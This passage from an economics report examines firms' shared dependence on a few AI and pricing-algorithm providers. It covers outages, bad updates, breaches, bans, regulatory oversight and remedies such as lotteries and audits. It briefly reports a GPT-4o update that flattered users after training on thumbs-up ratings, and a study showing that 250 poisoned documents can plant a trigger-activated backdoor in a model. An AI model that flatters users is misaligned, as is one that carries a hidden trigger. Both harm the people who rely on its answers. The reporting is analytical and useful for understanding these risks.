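| OpenAI, June 10, 2025 | More than 10 hours | A routine operating-system update disconnected many servers |
| Anthropic, April 28, 2026 | 1 hour 18 minutes | None in the incident notice |
| OpenAI, July 23, 2026 | 6 hours 42 minutes | Network maintenance at a supplier went wrong |
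| OpenAI, July 25, 2026 | 51 minutes, then 34 minutes | A configuration update didn't work with an internal service |
| Anthropic, November 23, 2026 | 1 hour 18 minutes | None in the incident notices |

During an outage on July 23, OpenAI itself had to wait for a supplier. OpenAI (2026) reported that its engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region after about an hour, but the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second wave of failures. Two days later, engineers fixed another fault by restoring the old configuration, but an automated system reinstalled the faulty one, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of that incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported that this was the company's fourth disruption in four days.

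Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes problems in April with both the company's chatbot and the API that businesses build on. In November, errors affected every size of current Claude model, according to notices in IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), so businesses could not have relied on switching to a smaller Claude model. Anthropic deployed a fix within 18 minutes, but the tracker continued to report problems for another hour.

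Less is known about what these outages cost businesses. The Standard's *ChatGPT restores service after login and loading outage* reports that one outage halted automated work for many users. No public estimate of losses seems to exist for any AI outage, and developers rarely reveal how many requests failed, so outages can't be ranked by size. The two Claude outages lasted as long as CrowdStrike's faulty file was in circulation, but Claude's clients could resume work when the service returned. The hourly cost of an outage will probably rise as firms give AI agents more work and keep fewer people who can take over.

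Switching providers is also harder when everyone does it at once. If a provider that handles 60% of all requests fails and all its clients move to the other providers, their load rises to two and a half times its normal level. A backup that worked when one firm tested it alone might then fail.

### When an update changes the model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch and finished about a day later. The company said that new training signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had launched the update after good results in automated tests and a trial with some users, although a few expert testers had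 said the model felt slightly off.

Businesses can often avoid unexpected changes to a model by requesting a dated version, which the developer promises not to change, but this doesn't protect them from faults in the systems that run the model. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's tests had not caught the problems that users were complaining about.

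A client that suspects a change can rerun old cases, go back to an earlier version if the developer still offers one, or have people make the decisions for a while, but it can't inspect what the developer changed. The February 2026 minutes of the Bank of England's AI consortium record that financial firms have limited visibility of update schedules and changes in models' performance.

Suppose an update cuts a model's approval rate for borrowers with thin credit files from 50% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a lender would need about 1,560 decisions from before the update and as many from after it. A lender that sees 100 such borrowers a week would need about 16 weeks after the update to collect them. Twenty such lenders could collect enough within a week if they combined their figures, but rivals have little reason to do so. Rerunning 300 old applications through the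 updated model would be quicker, since about 15 decisions would change if the model otherwise gave the same answers. However, a lender would have to do this routinely because it would not notice the change in its daily work.

### When an attacker gets in

In August 2025, attackers stole access credentials from Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. They used the credentials to copy records from the companies' customer databases. Google's security researchers dated the main thefts to August 8–18 and counted more than 700 organisations that might have lost data. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which compete to sell network security, were among the victims.

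A client in this position can disconnect the product, cancel every credential the provider holds and search its own records for signs of theft. It can't get the copied data back or check for itself that the provider's systems are clean. Disconnecting the product is the safe response, but it causes an outage for every client that does it. Drift's owner, Salesloft, took the whole chatbot offline in early September.

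An attacker who altered a model would be harder to notice than one who stole data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 poisoned documents in the training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number needed was nearly the same for a small model and one more than 20 times as large. Gibberish is easy to spot, though, and the experiment didn't test whether so few documents could bias a lending decision. There seems to be no public case of an attacker altering a commercial model that rival firms relied on for prices, loans or hiring.

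### When a provider is barred or withdraws

On March 31, 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored access on April 28. In the meantime, Microsoft's Bing, which used a model from the same developer, stayed available. People could also reach ChatGPT through software that hid their location, though a bank or hospital could hardly have used such software to get around a regulator.

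A provider can also cut off a client for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its Claude models. Windsurf, which makes AI coding software, said it had less than five days' notice. At the time, OpenAI was reported to be buying Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf regained full access in July after a different company bought it. With so little notice, a client can look for another way to access the same model or start testing a replacement, but it can't make the provider continue beyond what the contract requires.

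Firms can protect themselves from some of these risks by downloading a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A firm with its own copy can keep working if the developer goes offline or shuts down, and the model changes only when the firm installs a new version. If the firm runs the copy on rented computers, it still depends on the cloud provider.

Every copy of a model also has the same flaws. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and found in 2025 that 19% of the code the model wrote had serious security weaknesses. The figure rose to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A developer can fix a flaw for all users at once in a model it hosts, but it can't fix the copies on other firms' machines.

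Governments can't switch off those copies either, but they can restrict their use. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American firms' growing use of Chinese models with downloadable weights a security risk, The Record reported. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years. If Congress agreed, federal contractors would have to replace models that still worked. Any contractor that had trained its copy on its own records would have to repeat the training with another model.

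### How much do users depend on one model?

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could use it to measure dependence on the chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, before and after the ban. The first version of their paper, in 2023, covered more than 8,000 people and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. A later version, covering more than 36,000 people, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The early figure is therefore weak evidence that losing a chatbot severely hampers programmers, and in any case few firms had built ChatGPT into their work by March 2023.

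Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in companies with less. For a company worth 15 times its annual profit, 9% is more than a year's profit, far more than four weeks without a chatbot could plausibly cost. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways.

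*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading volume fell when ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with fresh news and in those with more short-term institutional owners. Alvin Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts the drop at about 6% across eight major outages between February and August 2023.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looked at small investors' trading during 21 full outages of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. For each share, it compared every five-minute period of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Across 2,340 companies, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Both estimates are statistically significant, though they rest on only 21 events. They probably understate how many trades involve AI, since some investors will have switched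 to another chatbot or traded on what they had already read.

Both studies found that prices moved less during outages, but they explain this differently. Cheng and colleagues think that fewer well-informed investors were trading, and they find that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. In the other study, He thinks that ChatGPT leads small investors to overreact together, a form of the correlated trading discussed in the previous section. One of that study's own results fits this explanation poorly. If ChatGPT pushed small investors to the same side of the market, the gap between their buying and selling should shrink during an outage. The study found no significant change, and its estimate was of a wider gap. It had no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it, so it can't settle the matter.

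Neither study found anything like a market shutdown. Cheng told Lee that there is no need to fear one because large financial institutions use several AI tools. That argument is reasonable if one developer fails, but less so if the failure is at a network company that several developers use.

### Which suppliers do financial supervisors oversee?

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, report serious incidents and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. The act also lets the EU's three financial supervisors demand information from critical suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. A supplier that doesn't cooperate with their inquiries can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.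 If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it, which would cut off many clients at once.

The supervisors named 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, as National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list.

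Britain has a separate regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them together. The Treasury first chose the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, effective July 13, 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

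None of these nine companies mainly develops AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do develop models and also offer other companies' models through their clouds, so a bank that uses a model this way may benefit from the oversight of that cloud. A bank that connects directly to OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't get this benefit. BlackRock comes closest to being a shared provider of decisions, because other fund managers, including some of its competitors, use its Aladdin software to help manage their investments and risks.

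In April 2026, before the Treasury had designated any companies, parliament's Treasury Committee criticised it for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The regime now covers the large cloud companies but not the specialist AI developers. The Treasury can add more companies at any time, though it expects the total to remain small.

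Designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and clients informed during major incidents. The British rules also require them to control changes to those services and plan for ending them. But oversight covers only the resilience of the services, and financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. If an update left a model running but made it refuse good borrowers at every bank that used it, each bank would still have to detect the problem itself. Wraight reports that in the regulators' 2026 survey, 54% of firms said they had difficulty applying their usual model checks to vendors' models. Dependence on critical suppliers is a high or severe concern for 40% of firms now, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

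## Which remedies would reduce the risk, and what would they cost?

A remedy for one harm may do nothing about another, or can make it worse. The rules for critical suppliers are meant to keep services running and don't address rents, while a ban on pooling rent data doesn't help a bank whose model has gone offline. If every lender adopts one combined credit score, fewer borrowers get the wrong answer, but all the lenders have to stop lending when the score fails.

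### Limits on data

Most American laws and settlements on rent software restrict the data that a vendor may pool. In the RealPage case, according to Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, prosecutors alleged that landlords supplied real-time, forward-looking records, including the terms of lease renewals. A vendor can learn much less from old data about what a neighboring landlord is about to do. But a vendor can try to raise its clients' joint profit without any of this data, as long as it knows that they compete and that it sets prices for all of them.

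The earlier example with many hotels, where demand is either 12 or 8, shows how much this matters. Suppose the vendor gives its software away and sets prices to maximize its clients' joint profit.

| Rule | Average price | Profit per hotel | Consumer surplus per hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.28 | 25.5 | 16.9 |
| Data limit that leaves forecasts as good as before | 4.28 | 25.5 | 16.9 |
| Data limit that makes forecasts worse | 3.80 | 23.8 | 20.8 |
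| Separate design for each hotel, no data limit | 3.33 | 23.1 | 23.1 |

In the second row, the vendor can predict demand well enough from each hotel's own bookings, so the limit changes nothing. In the third, the software can predict only 11 or 9 instead of 12 or 8. Because the software is less useful, hotels lose less by refusing it and undercutting the others, so the vendor has to halve its markup to keep them, which helps guests. In the last row, the vendor keeps all its data but must set each hotel's prices to maximise that hotel's own profit, taking the other hotels' prices as given. This removes the whole markup and keeps the better forecasts.

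Critics say data limits remove benefits. In *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements*, Abbott (2025) argues that cases like the one against RealPage may discourage firms from using pricing algorithms, which would make markets less efficient and hurt both producers and consumers. Harrington points out that a firm can gain by sharing its data even if no rival does, because a vendor also sells skill in using data. He adds that clients who receive only recommended prices almost certainly can't work out each other's records from those prices.

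These are good objections to banning all pooled data. They are weaker objections to a limit that applies only to shared vendors, because in Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal's model, pooling data lowers total welfare only when sellers use the same vendor.

### Separate design, and how to check it

A regulator can check a data limit by inspecting a database. Separate design is harder to check, because the regulator has to determine what the program maximises. Even a program with the right aim can overprice if it misjudges demand.

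Ershov and Lyons (2025), in *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors*, tested a cheap remedy for badly designed pricing algorithms. They collected algorithms from freelance programmers in a randomised trial on the hiring site Upwork, and from a language model. Prompting the programmers to focus on economic fundamentals helped them write algorithms that set prices closer to competitive levels. Algorithms with the wrong model of demand posed the greatest risk of high prices. The results may not carry over to a large vendor's engineers, because the trial used freelancers writing simple programs, but few remedies in this field have been tested in a trial.

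A vendor could also guard against misjudging demand by occasionally changing one hotel's price at random while leaving its neighbours' prices alone. The program would then learn how guests respond when only that hotel becomes more expensive. In the example, a 5% change costs a hotel about 0.25% of its profit on the rooms affected.

### Pay, threats and the number of clients

A ban on fees tied to results would stop a vendor from earning more when its clients' joint revenue rises. The ban would have to cover fees based on each client's own revenue, because the total of those fees also rises with joint revenue. Clients would lose some reassurance, since a vendor paid by results shares the loss if its product is bad. In a market with only a few firms, a vendor may be able to charge a larger flat fee for cartel prices, so the ban works best in markets with many firms.

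A rule against punishing clients who reject recommendations looks like better value. In the main model by Harrington and Ortner, a vendor that can't threaten to cut clients off has to lower its strong-demand price from 4.30 to the competitive benchmark of 4.00. The RealPage settlement contains a milder version of this rule.

The rule works only if managers have time to decide whether to override a price. Harrington and Ortner note that apartment rents change slowly enough for landlords to make that decision intelligently, while petrol prices often change within the day, so stations may have to automate pricing. The rule also fails if the firms themselves punish price cuts with a price war.

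*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) proposed regulating when and how firms set prices. Slower price changes weaken a vendor's threat because a client that overrides keeps its gain for longer before the vendor reacts. The effect is small in the hotel example, where limiting hotels to a quarter as many price changes would lower the vendor's price for strong demand from 4.30 to 4.21. Hotels would also be slower to cut prices when demand fell.

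*Third Party Pricing Algorithm and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington, 2020) considers a blunter rule, under which a vendor could supply only one firm in each market. In the paper, a vendor doesn't know which firms will adopt its algorithm, so it designs one that will do well if a client's rival also uses it. With two hotels and an even chance that the rival is also a client, the algorithm's average price is 3.91, compared with 3.33 if the vendor can have only one client.

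Harrington noted that if there is only one vendor, the rule would give only one firm the better forecasts, and that an authority would have to decide which firms compete. But the firms left out would give new vendors a reason to enter. His later work weakens the case for the rule. When the model includes firms' decisions to buy and the vendor's pursuit of profit, he finds that outsourcing doesn't reduce competition, although it can still harm consumers. The rule would also be unworkable for a general-purpose chatbot, which half the hotels in a town may already use.

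In the December 2025 working paper *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms*, Harrington and the legal scholar Samuel Weinstein proposed a new remedy for harm that, as Harrington describes it, a vendor causes without its clients' request, approval or knowledge. Such a remedy has to change what the vendor does. Harrington also complains that proposed remedies neglect the benefits of better forecasts. Separate design and protection for clients who override answer that complaint because they leave the forecasts alone, whereas a data limit may make them worse.

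### Mixing and combining models

Leading models from different developers made many of the same errors in the tests described earlier, so firms that buy from different developers may still share mistakes. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman proposed making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate hiring or lending. A cap on each algorithm's share would have changed little at pymetrics, where most of the overlap came from different models that scored the same games. Employers probably need different tests or different records, as well as different models, to make their errors differ.

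Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm produces every firm's ranking of applicants, a point that supporters of variety tend to overlook. With many algorithms, who ends up without a job also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

Firms could instead combine several models' scores. Averaging nine scores with independent errors cuts the typical error by two-thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, as they did for the nine models that Kohli tested, averaging cuts the typical error by only about a third, and the firm still pays for nine models. Firms that use the same combined score would also still make the same remaining errors about each applicant.

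### A lottery for close decisions

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires some randomness. They draw partly on Broome's view of fair chances and partly on the worry that if decision-makers all keep choosing the same people, they stop learning about the rest.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five employers, which all use one vendor's ranking and each interview 300 people. Of the top 200 applicants, 80% would do the job well. The share is 55% for the next 100, 50% for the 100 after that and 25% for the rest. Each employer could interview the top 200 and fill its other 100 interview slots by lottery from the applicants ranked 201–400, instead of interviewing the top 300.

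| How employers choose | Good applicants among each employer's 300 | Applicants with no interview anywhere | Good applicants with no interview anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 300 | 215 | 700 | 200 |
| Lottery for ranks 201–400, separate draws | 212.5 | 606 | 153 |
| Lottery for ranks 201–400, one draw for all employers | 212.5 | 700 | 202.5 |
| Lottery for everyone, separate draws | 124.5 | 168 | 70 |

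With separate draws, each employer loses 2.5 good applicants out of 215, or 1.2%, and 94 more people get at least one interview. But the people ranked 201–300 can expect two or three interviews each instead of five.

Each employer needs a separate lottery draw. If the vendor draws once and sends every employer the result, the lottery only changes which people get no interview, not how many. The employers can still share a vendor because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, a shared algorithm need not be deterministic. One vendor could easily run five separate draws.

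A narrow lottery can't help someone whom the shared model badly underrates. In the example, 150 good applicants rank below 400 and still get no interview. A lottery for everyone would reach most of them, but each employer would then interview 42% fewer good applicants. Employers therefore lose little when a lottery corrects small errors near the cut-off, but much more when it corrects large ones. The band should be narrower for loans, where a bad choice costs much more than a wasted interview. A lottery doesn't create jobs, but it gives employers some evidence about people they would otherwise never have met.

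### A second provider

A backup AI product protects a firm only from faults it doesn't share with the main product. If each product is down for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, and their failures are independent, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. But if both run on the same model, which is down for 0.8% of the year, and each product's own faults cause the rest of its downtime, they will be down together for about 70 hours. The backup then prevents less than a day of downtime a year. Any update to the model also changes both products at once, and if a government bars the model's developer, the firm loses both.

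A firm that wants a real backup therefore has to find out which model and which cloud each vendor uses, and practise switching between them. The two Claude outages described in the previous section each lasted 78 minutes, so a firm that needed two hours to move its work to another model would have gained nothing. Switching within ten minutes would have avoided most of the disruption.

A firm can practise using its backup by sending it a small share of ordinary work every day, perhaps 50 of a lender's 1,000 applications. This tests the connection. If the lender runs those 50 through both models, it may also notice when an update changes one of them. The firm must pay for a second contract, run a second set of checks, and maintain instructions for both models. It may also have to pay for reserved capacity, in case many other firms switch to the same backup at once.

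Providers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In security software, however, that wait also means most clients get protection against a new attack two hours later.

### Who could act?

Client firms have good reason to prepare for outages, which cost them money. They have less reason to deal with shared rejections. In the lottery example, the employers bear the loss in accuracy and the applicants get most of the benefit. Client firms have even less reason to worry about coordination, because it raises their profits.

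Schwartz (2026) proposes a duty of care for firms that use pricing algorithms. It would cover "gullible agents", meaning algorithms that can reliably collude without any human agreement or intent. A firm could partly meet this duty by testing its algorithm against copies of that algorithm before using it. But the firm can't tell how many of its rivals use the same provider, or change how the provider designed the product.

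A specialist pricing vendor has price records that, in Harrington's view, would make it a good cartel hub. An honest vendor could use the same records to check whether its clients' prices rise as more of their rivals sign up. Similarly, a hiring vendor can count the people it has screened out at every employer. The developer of a general-purpose model has less information, because it may see a question about room rates without learning what the hotel finally charged.

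Model developers' published rules do little to stop chatbots from separately settling on high prices. In late 2025, the usage policies of OpenAI and Google prohibited illegal activity in general terms. That covers a manager who asks a chatbot to help fix prices with a rival, but not two hotels whose chatbots each arrive at a high price on their own, since that is usually legal. Developers could also test their models in simulated markets before release. Because so many firms use the same few models, correcting one model could affect many markets, but so could an overcorrection like the one that pushed GPT-5-mini's prices almost down to cost.

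Courts may be able to do more now than in Turner's day. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that pricing algorithms help courts overcome two old obstacles, which are that parallel prices are ambiguous evidence and that courts lack a remedy that does more good than harm. A judge can ban an anticompetitive algorithm without setting a price. The argument is convincing for a program with a fixed rule, but Turner's objection still applies to a language model whose advice changes with the wording of the question.

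Some failures are beyond what one firm can fix. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between AI agents under one organisation's control, agents that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. The further a firm moves from the first setting, the more it depends on shared rules and public infrastructure. Rival shops whose pricing agents react to each other online are in the last setting. No shop can correct the result alone, and the shops can't safely agree on a remedy because an agreement about pricing might itself be illegal. The regulator therefore has to act, but it often doesn't know which shops use which model.

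### What would have to be measured

A pricing vendor's most useful disclosure would be its share of each local market over time. Outsiders could then run Harrington's adoption test without guessing who the clients are. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* says the results could also help prove a breach of Article 101 in Europe.

Harrington suggests that an auditor with access to the algorithm itself could feed it different adoption rates and see how its prices respond. In the hotel example, suppose the auditor raises the adoption rate from half the hotels to all of them. If the vendor only seeks licence fees, its price rises from 4.00 to 4.33 when demand is strong but falls from 2.67 to 2.33 when demand is weak. If the vendor is managing a cartel, its price rises in both cases, from 4.57 to 6.00 when demand is strong and from 3.24 to 4.00 when demand is weak.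 A rise at most levels of demand therefore suggests an unlawful agreement. Plaintiffs can't get this access until a judge has let their case proceed, but a regulator could make it a condition of a settlement.

Hiring vendors should test for racial gaps position by position, because the gaps at pymetrics didn't show up in the totals. If a model recommends 60% of one group and 48% of another, which is exactly the four-fifths limit, an auditor needs about 270 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and many positions will never attract that many. An auditor who tests 1,000 fair positions at the usual 5% level will also find a significant gap against any given group in about 25 of them by chance. It would make sense to retest a suspicious position on new applicants before changing the model.

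None of these audits would show whether the same person fails at several vendors. To find out, researchers need records that follow applicants or borrowers from one vendor to the next, with names replaced by codes. The terms of the pymetrics study are a workable model for access, but that study covered one vendor that chose to cooperate. Vendors with worse results have less reason to volunteer, so a regulator would probably have to require them to take part.
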